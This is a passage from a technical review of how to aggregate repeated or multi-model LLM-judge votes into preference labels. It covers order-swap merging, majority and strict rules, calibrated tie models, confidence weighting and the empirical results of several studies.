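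P(first) = Σ P(r) · P(first after r)

Suppose 60 percent of the possible rationales lead to a probability of 0.98 for response 1, and the other 40 percent lead to 0.02. The judge's overall probability for response 1 is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596. A single rationale gives either 0.98 or 0.02, and both look like near certainty. Averaging the probabilities from several sampled rationales brings the result closer to 0.596.

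Sampling many rationales may therefore restore much of the spread that a single rationale removes. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this. They generated one rationale per run with greedy decoding, and they note that they didn't combine many. The restored spread may also differ from the spread without rationales, because writing out reasons can change which response the judge prefers.

Hidden probabilities are less of a problem when a job samples several rationales. With ten rationales in this example, averaging the probabilities gives a standard error of 0.149, and counting the verdicts gives 0.155. The two errors are close because each rationale nearly determines its verdict.

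### Merging the two orders

After an order swap, a labeling job can combine the verdicts from the two orders, or it can average the probabilities and take one verdict from the average. Suppose the judge gives response 1 a 0.9 probability of being better in one order and 0.4 in the other. The separate verdicts disagree, so they produce a tie, but the averaged probability is 0.65, which favors response 1. The two methods can differ only when the order of the responses changes the verdict.

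That happens often with weak judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B write a rationale and then choose the first response, the second or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7 percent when they took the most likely verdict for each order and then merged the two, and 73.1 percent when they merged the orders before taking the most likely verdict. The same change raised accuracy on MT-Bench from 57.5 to 78.1 percent. GPT-4o gained far less on RewardBench, going from 88.1 to 88.4 percent with a rationale and from 89.3 to 90.3 percent without one.

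If the job merges first and then stores only the winner, it turns two conflicting verdicts into a confident label, which produces a large error when the label is wrong. With this method, Llama's average squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.240 to 0.265, on a scale from 0 to 1. Storing the merged distribution's mean as a soft label instead reduced the error to 0.222, with the same accuracy of about 73 percent.

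The same choice arises with sampled votes. Suppose all three votes in one order favor response 1, while the votes in the other order favor response 2 by 2 to 1. Taking the majority within each order gives each response one win, so they tie. Pooling all six votes puts response 1 ahead 4 to 2. Pooling requires no extra votes and keeps the information that the judge was unanimous in one order and divided in the other.

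### Requiring more than half of the votes

A stricter rule accepts a result only if more than half of the votes support it. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of votes, one side always has more than half, so the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. The rule can leave a case without a result when judges give scores or can declare a tie.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared this rule with others. They wrote five paraphrases of each judging prompt and ran each one at a temperature close to zero. They then combined the five scores and measured the result's correlation with human scores (1 is perfect) on three datasets. They call the strict rule "plurality", which usually means having the most votes, whether or not that is more than half.

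| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score with over half the votes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the average as fallback | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The strict rule performs best on all three datasets, but the comparison is probably biased in its favor. On tasks with more than two possible scores, only 58.7 percent of cases had a score with over half the votes. Without a fallback, the rule gives no result to correlate with human scores in the other 41 percent. Subasic and colleagues don't explicitly say that they left these cases out, but they compare the rule to discarding data points on which annotators don't agree enough. The remaining cases are those where all the wordings tend to give the same score, which are likely to be easier.

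The version with a fallback gives a result for every case, so it can be compared more fairly with the plain average. It beats the average on Upheld but does worse on the other two datasets. For a job that has to label everything, these results favor the average, which also beats the most common score on every dataset. A job that can discard some comparisons might still use the strict rule as a filter, though the votes on the discarded comparisons also cost money.

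The experiment also can't show how much of the gain comes from rewording, because Subasic and colleagues didn't compare the five wordings with five sampled runs of a single wording. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging repeatedly.

### Votes from different models

All of these rules also work when the votes come from different models, and the choice between median and mean can then matter. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade simulated legal consultations from 0 to 1, and used the median of the three grades. On one measure, how well a memo addressed the necessary legal issues, using the mean instead would have changed 51 percent of 31,640 grades by more than 0.05.

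They prefer the median because two judges who agree can overrule a third who is unusually strict or lenient. Grades of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67, a grade that no judge gave. For a preference label, however, 0.67 is useful because it shows that one judge disagreed. Their check measures how much the two rules differ but doesn't establish which is closer to legal experts' opinion.

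A third option is to combine the judges' probabilities with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. One very confident judge can then override the others. Suppose three judges give response 1 probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01. The ordinary mean is 0.54, so response 1 wins. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the two responses' probabilities sum to one, is 0.35, so response 2 wins. When Liu and colleagues combined their six judges this way with equal weights, the average correlation with human rankings was 0.304. The best single judge in each test averaged 0.341, but a developer would need human labels to identify that judge.

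Some methods try to estimate each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts from provisional labels such as the majority verdicts. It estimates how often each judge disagrees with those labels, recomputes the labels with more weight on the more reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. It can't improve on a plain count when all the votes are repeated samples from one judge with one prompt, because every vote is then equally reliable.

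The method also assumes that judges make errors independently of each other, given the true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fits language models poorly, because they share training data, architectures and prompt templates. If three related models make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence that all three are reliable and gives less weight to a better judge that disagrees with them.

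*AGORA* (2026) estimates reliability with a different statistical model, which also shares evidence between the qualities the judges rate. Across 100 randomly chosen groups of judges, it matched human rankings better than the mean and other standard rules. Its advantage over the mean was larger when the judges differed more in reliability. Dawid and Skene's method needed several times as much data to reach the same accuracy. However, because AGORA learns only from the judges, it inherits any bias they all share.

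## Combining verdicts with the help of human labels

Human labels can help correct biases that can't be detected from the votes alone, such as a judge declaring ties much more or less often than people do. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule for combining votes that makes this correction. The rule has only three adjustable numbers, so a small set of human-labeled examples is enough to fit it.

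### From vote counts to a label

Suppose a judge votes 12 times on responses A and B, six times in each order. Five votes favor A, three favor B and four are ties. The rule turns these counts into two features, a margin s and a tie feature t:

s = ½ · ln[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)] = ½ · ln(6/4) = 0.203

t = ln[(ties + 1) / (all votes + 1)] = ln(5/13) = −0.956

The margin is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. The tie feature is 0 when every vote is a tie and falls as ties become rarer. The added 1s are smoothing constants that keep the logarithms finite when a count is zero.

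The features then go into a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which is the formula that reward models use with Davidson's 1970 extension for ties. Each possible label gets a weight:

A: e^u, B: e^(−u), tie: e^η, where u = β · s and η = η₀ + γ · t

Each label's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The slope β sets how much the margin counts, and the slope γ sets how much the tie votes count. The tie baseline η₀ makes ties more or less likely on every comparison.

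The last step picks the label with the lowest expected error. Choosing the wrong response counts as an error of 2, while missing a tie or wrongly declaring one counts as 1. The expected error is therefore P(tie) + 2 · P(B) for answering A and P(A) + P(B) for declaring a tie. The table shows the calculation for the 12 votes, with illustrative slopes of β = 2 and γ = 1.

| Tie baseline η₀ | P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) | Error if A | Error if tie | Error if B | Label |
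|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.30 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.325 | 0.208 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.26 | Tie |

With these error sizes, the rule selects a response only if its probability is above one half. At a baseline of 1.0, A is still the most probable label, but its probability of 0.467 is too low. A developer who considers all errors equally bad should instead store the most probable label, which is A in both rows.

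To fit the three numbers, the developer runs the judge on the calibration set and compares the model's probabilities with the human labels. Small changes to β, γ or η₀ usually leave every final label as it was, so counting wrong labels gives an optimizer no direction to move in. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead minimize a penalty that changes smoothly:

[P(B) − b]² + [P(B) + P(tie) − c]²

Here b is 1 if people preferred B, and c is 1 if they preferred B or called a tie. Both are 0 otherwise. For the first row of the table, the penalty is 0.27 if people preferred A, 0.34 if they called a tie and 0.87 if they preferred B.

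Because β is always positive, the rule never picks the response with fewer votes. In a job without ties, it picks the same winners as a plain count, and fitting β improves only the soft labels. The probability of A is then (a + 1)^β / [(a + 1)^β + (b + 1)^β], where a and b are now the numbers of votes for A and B. A 9 to 0 vote gives 0.99 if β is 2, but only 0.81 if β is 0.62, the average value that Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted for translations into German.

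### Tie rates depend on the judge and the prompt

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested three wordings of a judging prompt on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as ties. With one wording, 12.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts were ties; with another, 37.6 percent were. If the verdicts are simply counted, these differences carry over into the labels.

Leaving out the tie option avoids this problem but can increase position bias. On the same pairs, they measured the bias as the difference between the numbers of first-position and second-position verdicts, divided by their sum. When Gemini had to choose, the bias was 14.5 percent toward the first position. They report that a tie option cut it to 3.1 percent, but they included ties in the divisor. Their formula gives 5.0 percent (21 out of 419).

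A tie option doesn't always make verdicts steadier. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran four judges on news summaries with two prompt layouts. Adding the option reduced outright reversals between the two presentation orders in seven of eight settings, but the share of pairs with any change of verdict rose in six of the eight, because judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never used the option, yet adding it raised the share of pairs on which its verdict changed from 53.2 to 69.8 percent in one layout.

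The judges changed their verdicts much less often when they also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two. In a version of the test that judged four criteria separately, the analysis and the tie option together reduced these changes by 44 to 65 percent. However, the judges then named the same winner in both orders only 9 to 29 percent of the time, and most of the other verdicts were ties. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't check whether these ties were right.

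### What fitting gained

In their main experiment, Dadkhahi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with built-in reasoning, at a temperature of 0.5. They tested it on two sets of translations, labeled by the majority of six human ratings, and on six tasks from RewardBench 2. For each task, they fitted the rule on a random 5 percent of the comparisons, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, along with the score for always answering "tie".

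| Task | Always "tie" | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Fitted, 4 votes | Fitted, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.3 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 50.0 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Math | 49.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 49.8 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Focus | 49.5 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Ties | 71.6 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
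| Chinese to English | 18.3 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 60.7 |
| English to German | 23.7 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 |

The fitted rule was the most accurate on every task and improved with more votes, though the gains mostly leveled off near 12. Majority voting got slightly worse with more votes on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. One likely reason is that even splits, which can count as ties, are less common among 12 votes than among four. With 12 votes, fitting also improved the results of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B, by 5 to 21 points on RewardBench 2.

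On the Chinese translations, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the rule with eight individual raters, measuring each against the majority of the other raters. With 12 votes, the rule beat seven of the eight. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers had fitted it to consensus labels, including how often the consensus was a tie.

### How much of the gain comes from knowing the tie rate

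The same advantage affects the comparison with majority voting. The fitted rule learns from the calibration set how common ties are in the test data, while majority voting has no such information. On Factuality, where 53.3 percent of the correct labels are ties, the fitted rule beats always answering "tie" by only 0.3 points with four votes and by 3.3 points with 12. On the other RewardBench 2 tasks, it beats always answering "tie" by 10 to 23 points with 12 votes, so it clearly uses more than the tie rate there.

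The tie rate is high because Dadkhahi and colleagues labeled a pair a tie if RewardBench 2 marks both responses as acceptable or both as unacceptable. Every task except Ties has one right response among four, so three of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong responses, and about half of all pairs are ties. A judge gets no credit for preferring the less bad of two wrong answers, even though that preference might be useful in preference labeling.

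In their detailed results for Factuality, when one response was right and the other wrong, majority voting picked the right one about 81 percent of the time. The fitted rule did so only 34 percent of the time and called 63 percent of these pairs ties. Its advantage came entirely from pairs whose correct label was a tie, where it was right 75 percent of the time and majority voting 8 percent. For a job that requires labels showing which response is better, storing this rule's verdicts would lose most of the useful labels.

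On the Chinese translations, the rule did the opposite and declared fewer ties. Majority voting had called about 49 percent of the pairs ties, compared with 18 percent in the human labels. The prompt had told the judge to treat a tie as the default. Among pairs that had a winner, the fitted rule raised the share of winners correctly identified from 49 to 60 percent. Changing the prompt alone didn't have the same effect. Another prompt produced too few ties, and fitting still reduced the average error by about 0.04, as it had with the original prompt.

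A fairer baseline would let majority voting use the calibration set too. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) had already found this problem in tests of automatic translation metrics, where accuracy that gives credit for ties puts metrics that rarely predict them at a disadvantage. Before comparing the metrics, they add ties to each metric's scores, choosing the amount that gives the best result. Someone running a labeling job could similarly declare a tie unless one response leads by a certain number of votes, and use the calibration set to choose that number.

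Dadkhahi and colleagues don't report such a baseline, and their fitted rule may not be much better than that baseline would be. With the average values they fitted for Math, a 12 to 0 vote produces a winner, but an 11 to 1 vote counts as a tie.

They did include one baseline that used the labels, putting the labeled calibration comparisons into the judge's prompt as examples (*few-shot prompting*). On precise instruction following, the only task for which they report this result, the fitted rule did much better. This only partly answers the objection, because the few-shot judge made just two runs at temperature 0, and seeing examples may not teach a judge how often to declare a tie.

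### Which labels to collect, and how many

The calibration set can be small. In Dadkhahi and colleagues' tests, the average error fell quickly as the set grew to 60 to 80 comparisons, and changed by less than 0.002 beyond about 100. Even 20 comparisons were enough to clearly beat majority voting on Math and on translations into German.

The comparisons used to fit the values have to come from the same kind of task as the one being judged. Values fitted on the Chinese translations gave an average error on Math that was 0.159 higher than values fitted on Math itself. Adding that to the rule's error at 12 votes gives about 0.44, which is worse than majority voting's 0.384. Values fitted on any one of Focus, Math and Safety worked almost equally well on the other two.

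Whether a rule transfers depends on more than the tie rate. Factuality has about as many ties as Focus, but using its values on Focus raised the error by 0.089. Dadkhahi and colleagues conclude that transfer also depends on how often the judge itself declares ties. A developer who changes the judge or the prompt should therefore refit the rule, which requires new votes on the calibration set but no new human labels.

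People must also be allowed to answer "tie". *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal the tie rate. If 60 percent of people pick A when they have to choose, there may be no ties, or half of the people may see a tie while 30 percent prefer A and 20 percent prefer B. The paper's model also uses Davidson's formula, but adds a position bias for each judge and an error pattern for each human rater. The position bias has opposite signs in the two orders, so swapping the order can separate it from a real preference.

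### Weighting votes by confidence

Another way to improve on a plain count is to weight each vote by the judge's confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that gets a confidence score for each chain of reasoning, turns the scores into weights, and picks the answer with the largest total weight. A temperature setting controls how much the weights differ, and at very high values the method becomes a plain majority vote.

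Good weights could greatly reduce the number of votes needed. Suppose each vote is independently right 60 percent of the time. If right votes count twice as much as wrong ones, nine votes give the right label 90 percent of the time. With equal weights, reaching 90 percent takes about 40 votes.

Weighting votes by confidence did not help Dadkhahi and colleagues' judges. The researchers measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in each response, adjusted for length. With 12 votes, the accuracy of weighted voting was within 1.5 points of majority voting on all eight tasks, and higher on only one. The token probabilities varied little between rationales, so the weights were nearly equal. Asking the judge to state its confidence didn't solve this, because it almost always reported high confidence.

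They also tried combining the confidence scores for each verdict by taking their minimum, mean or product. With 12 votes, this was 3.7 points better than majority voting on Focus but 4.0 points worse on precise instruction following.

Weighting votes by the model's stated confidence helped in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4.1 nano voted 16 times on each item in eight classification tasks. Confidence scores from 0 to 10 worked best, followed by three verbal confidence levels and then a plain majority vote. The prompt for the plain majority didn't ask about confidence, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gain.

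Weighting votes by a judge's confidence helps only if the judge is more confident in its right votes than in its wrong ones on the same comparison. If it is just as confident in its mistakes, the weights cannot correct an error it makes consistently. The calibration set can be used to check this before the weights are applied. The weights can also come from a separate model trained to recognize faulty rationales.

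### Asking a model to merge the rationales

Counting verdicts leaves out the reasoning in the rationales. If four rationales describe a response as complete and one identifies a bug in it, a model that reads all five might recognize that the bug should determine the verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested two ways of having a model read the sampled outputs together. *Universal self-consistency* gives the model all the outputs and asks it to select the most consistent answer. *Generative self-aggregation* asks it to write a new answer after reading them.

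With 12 votes, universal self-consistency beat majority voting by 5.1 points on both Factuality and the Chinese translations. On the translations, it came within 1.7 points of the fitted rule without using any human labels. But it was worse than majority voting on the other six tasks, by as much as 6.3 points on Ties. Generative self-aggregation beat majority voting on only the same two tasks, by 3.7 points on Factuality and 1.1 on the Chinese translations. Both methods add a model call for every comparison, with all the rationales as input.

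Among the cases Dadkhahi and colleagues analyzed in detail, majority voting's tie rate differed most from the human tie rate on these two tasks. The merging model may therefore have gained accuracy by declaring a different number of ties, rather than by reasoning better about the responses. Overall accuracy is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Fitting weights for several judges

When votes come from different models, human labels can also show which judges to trust. Liu and colleagues trained a small network that takes the score distributions of their six judges and sets each judge's weight for each response. This raised the average correlation with human scores by 0.079 compared with equal weights. Fixed weights, based on how large the judges' errors were and how much those errors overlapped, did about as well as the best single judge in each test. The network's lead over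 the best single judge wasn't statistically significant in the original ten tests. It became significant after they added six more tests, with an average lead of 0.039.

A more flexible rule needs more labels. If seven judges can each answer A, B or tie, their verdicts can form 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns. A table with a separate prediction for each pattern can represent any relationship between the judges, but a few hundred labels will leave most of it empty. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules, including averages and weighted sums, on four datasets with between 20 and 800 labels for fitting. The simpler rules had lower average error in 16 of 20 cases, 11 of them by a statistically clear margin.

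The tables performed best on artificial data in which the right label depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. Having enough labels is also a problem, on a smaller scale, with repeated votes from one judge. Twelve votes with ties allowed can produce 91 different sets of counts, too many to estimate separately from 100 labels. Dadkhahi and colleagues' rule has only three numbers to fit.

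Zhu and colleagues suggest using about a quarter of the labels to choose the judges, half to fit the candidate rules, and the last quarter to choose among those rules. Testing many rules on the same few labels makes it likely that the top-scoring rule won by luck.

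## What voting gained and lost with prompted judges

Early experiments with off-the-shelf judges gave mixed results on whether voting helps. Researchers at Anthropic found a small gain from averaging five rationales, while researchers at Google lost up to five points by averaging 16. In 2026 tests with much stronger judges, most changes were between a one-point loss and a three-point gain.

### Five rationales at Anthropic, 16 at Google

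*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced RLAIF, tested how well judges could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless response in 438 comparisons. About half were deliberately subtle, such as one between an evasive refusal and a harmless reply that engaged with the question. Larger models did much better when they reasoned before answering. Sampling five rationales and averaging the resulting probabilities gave "a further small boost". The text gives no number for this boost, and a gain of one percentage point would mean only about four more correct labels.

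Bai and colleagues sampled one rationale per comparison for their training labels instead of voting over several. The judge's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and chat models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. To soften the labels, Bai and colleagues limited every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6. This required no additional rationales, but it turned nearly every label into 0.4 or 0.6, whether the decision was close or clear. Voting over five rationales could have distinguished a 3 to 2 split from a unanimous vote, but it would have required about 731,000 additional rationales for the 182,831 comparisons in the training set.

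To test averaging on summaries, Lee and colleagues sampled rationales from PaLM 2, choosing each token from the 40 most likely, and averaged the resulting probabilities over both orders of the summaries.

| Rationales per order | Temperature | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

With 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, a loss of 5.2 points is too large to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produces worse rationales than greedy decoding. They read some of the rationales but found no common pattern that would explain the loss.

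The table has no result for a single rationale at the higher temperatures, so it can't show how voting alone affected agreement. If a single rationale at temperature 1 gave 70 percent agreement, the higher temperature lowered agreement by 8 points and voting recovered 2.8 of them. If it gave 72.8 percent, voting gained nothing. Either way, greedy decoding was the better choice for a developer with this judge.

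Another of their results supports the explanation that the rationales got worse. Voting over four rationales gave agreement within 0.4 points of voting over 16. If the additional errors at high temperature had been mostly random, 16 rationales should have removed noticeably more of them than four. The errors were probably on comparisons where most rationales at that temperature led to the wrong verdict, so more votes would not correct them.

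Changing the temperature can create errors that more votes won't fix, because it changes how often the judge reasons correctly. If, on one comparison, 80 percent of rationales reach the right verdict at a temperature of 0.3 but only 45 percent do at 1.0, a majority vote over many rationales will be right at 0.3 and wrong at 1.0.

The two early findings are compatible if Anthropic's single rationale was also a random sample, since voting can improve on one sample and still do worse than greedy decoding. Google's worse results with voting may also be specific to older models. PaLM 2 had not been trained with reinforcement learning at that point, and temperature hardly affected the newer judges in *AgentJudgeBench*.

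### Several explanations before a score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, did find a gain over greedy decoding. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored pairs of responses to 80 questions from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher average score won. Three of the researchers labeled each pair as a win, tie or loss, and their majority label was treated as correct. Single runs used temperature 0, and repeated runs used temperature 1.

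| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, explanation afterwards | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one run | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three runs | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six runs | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three runs in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

Wang and colleagues report total gains of 9.8 points for GPT-4 and 14.3 for ChatGPT, mostly from writing the explanation before the scores and from adding runs with the answers in the other order. For ChatGPT, writing the explanation first gained 8.2 points, repeating the same request three times instead of once gained only 0.6, and adding three runs in the other order gained 5.5. For GPT-4, the same steps gained 3.8, 2.2 and 3.8 points. Splitting six runs between the two orders gained 1.6 points more for GPT-4 and 3.1 more for ChatGPT than using one order for all six.

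The gains from repetition are too small to measure reliably with 80 questions. GPT-4's gain of 2.2 points corresponds to fewer than two questions. If voting changes a share c of the labels, the net change in accuracy over N comparisons has a standard error of about √(c/N). Even if voting over three runs changed only 10 percent of the labels, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of runs and the temperature for ChatGPT. Accuracy stopped improving at about three runs. Temperatures of 0.2 and 1.4 gave worse results than 0.6 or 1.0. They attribute this to the runs being too similar at low temperatures and of lower quality at high ones.

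### Judging responses about images

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, tested voting on 1,250 comparisons of responses to questions about images. The judges voted between one and nine times, with the responses in a random order each time. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over three types of task, rose from 60.3 percent with one vote to 62.7 percent with seven. GPT-4o mini's accuracy stayed about the same. Two open models were less accurate with five votes than with one, Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B by 2.6.

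Both open models scored below 50 percent with five votes, so they had many settled errors, which can explain why voting lowered their accuracy. The scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues built the test. About three quarters of the comparisons are ones that four small models had all misjudged, including Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller version of the judge that lost 1.7 points. When they drew comparisons at random from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95 percent. A normal labeling job would contain far fewer comparisons on which voting lowers accuracy.

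The experiment also provides little evidence about sampling different rationales, because its settings allowed hardly any variation. The temperature was 0.2, and at each step the judge sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reached 20 percent. One token usually covers that much, so this was close to greedy decoding.

Most differences between votes therefore probably came from the random order of the responses, which doesn't raise or lower accuracy on average. If a judge always picks whichever response comes first, each vote is right half the time, and a majority of nine votes is also right half the time. Some of the reported changes may be due to chance.

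### Checking requirements in long outputs

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger judges, sampled at temperature 1. They gave each judge one output and one requirement and asked whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people had independently labeled every case and agreed on 90.4 percent. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

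The voting test covered a fifth of the benchmark, with six judges and up to nine votes. The table shows the change in points compared with one random vote.

| Judge | Research, 3 votes | Research, 9 votes | Coding, 3 votes | Coding, 5 votes | Coding, 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.9 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
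| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

On coding, the average gain across the six judges was 1.6 points with three votes, 1.9 with five and 1.6 with nine. On research reports, it was 0.4 points with three votes and 0.7 with nine. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes and checking whether more are worth the cost.

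Peng and colleagues explain GPT-OSS-120B's decline on coding by dividing the requirements into two groups. For 80.2 percent of them, the judge was right in most of its nine runs. For the other 19.8 percent, it was usually wrong, and the share of correct labels fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 6.5 percent with three and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the same nine runs were used to form the groups. But the explanation is sound, and it matches the rise and fall that Chen and colleagues described for mixtures of easy and hard questions.

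The 3.6-point drop probably makes voting look more harmful than it was. Accuracy fell from 10.5 percent to zero on 19.8 percent of the requirements, which lowers ordinary accuracy by only 2.1 points, and voting raised accuracy somewhat on the other group. The reported scores use *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that the output met and on those it failed. Peng and colleagues calculate it for each of four categories and average the results.

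This gives a few cases a very large weight. The coding part of the voting test has about 169 cases, and only 18 of them are in the planning category. If failed requirements are as common there as in the full benchmark, about three of those 18 are failures. Changing the judge's answer on one of these would change the overall score by about four points. The gains of three or four points on coding are uncertain for the same reason.

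Changing the prompt had larger effects than voting. On the same coding cases, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Many errors settled under one prompt were evidently not settled under another.

### Three votes on contracts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, found even less benefit in a legal task. The models read a contract and a statement about it, then decided whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The test included three language models and Jev, a model that picks its answers from a fixed list.

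On 30 contracts, each model answered the same request 12 times. It also answered 12 more times using four layouts, which varied how many statements it saw and how many answers it had to give. On another 93 contracts, the models used only the varied layouts. A label needed two of three votes, and a three-way split counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over every eligible set of three answers, such as the 220 sets from 12 identical requests, so the outcome didn't depend on which three answers were drawn.

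| Model | One answer, 93 contracts | Change with 3 votes, same request, 30 contracts | Change with 3 votes, varied layouts, 30 contracts | Change with 3 votes, varied layouts, 93 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 75.3% | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 0.0 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

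The 95 percent confidence interval for each of these changes includes zero. Varying the layout seemed to help slightly on the first 30 contracts, but three of the four models did worse with it on the other 93.

Gemini gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests on each of the 30 contracts, so voting couldn't change anything. Voting couldn't fix most of Jev's errors either, because 74 percent of its wrong or invalid answers on the 93 contracts came from contracts on which it gave the same wrong answer all 12 times. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 42 percent, and the rest came from contracts on which its answers varied or were sometimes invalid. Voting still didn't help, because it overruled correct answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

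These results are stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. With 93 contracts, each contract is worth 1.1 points, so a true gain of about a point could easily go unnoticed.

### When voting is likely to help

These experiments disagree partly because they used different baselines. Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared votes with the average single answer, while Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared them with greedy decoding. A developer who already uses greedy decoding can't assume that switching to three votes will bring the 1.6 points that Peng and colleagues' judges gained on coding, because Frohn's test showed that the gain over greedy decoding can be smaller or larger.

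Temperature matters most for judges whose reasoning gets worse with random sampling, as PaLM 2's apparently did. For such a judge, comparing a greedy run with a few single samples first can save the cost of a large vote.

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily gain more from voting. In Peng and colleagues' main test of coding records, five votes raised Kimi K2.6's score by 3.0 points from 84.3 percent, DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4.3 from 81.3, Seed 2.0 Pro's by 0.3 from 78.7, and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.0 from 74.0. The gain depends on how many of a judge's errors are random, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

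The type of task affects how much a judge's answers vary between runs. Coding records are seven times as long as the research reports, and evidence about one requirement may be spread over many steps, so a judge can find it in one run and miss it in another. That may be why voting helped more on coding. A judge comparing two short chat responses has less to overlook. Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges, for example, mostly repeated their errors on the preference comparisons in LLMBar.

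Any gain from voting also looks smaller on preference labels than on a task with definite answers. Suppose 85 of every 100 people prefer the first response. Changing a label from the second response to the first raises its expected agreement with people from 15 to 85 percent, a gain of 70 points rather than the 100 it would be with a definite answer. If voting corrects a net 2 percent of labels on comparisons like this, measured agreement rises by only 1.4 points.

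A developer needs a fairly large test to detect plausible gains from voting. If voting changes 5 percent of the labels, the standard error of the net change is 1.6 points with 200 labeled comparisons and 0.5 points with 2,000. A one-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller test and would be only about twice the standard error in the larger one.

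## What voting gained with judges trained to write rationales

A developer can train a judge on comparisons with known answers, rewarding it whenever its rationale ends in the right verdict. Extra votes can then help more, because training can turn comparisons the judge usually gets wrong into ones it usually gets right. Suppose training raises the chance of a right verdict on one comparison from 0.4 to 0.6. A single vote is then right 20 percentage points more often, while a majority of nine votes is right 47 points more often, rising from 27 to 73 percent.

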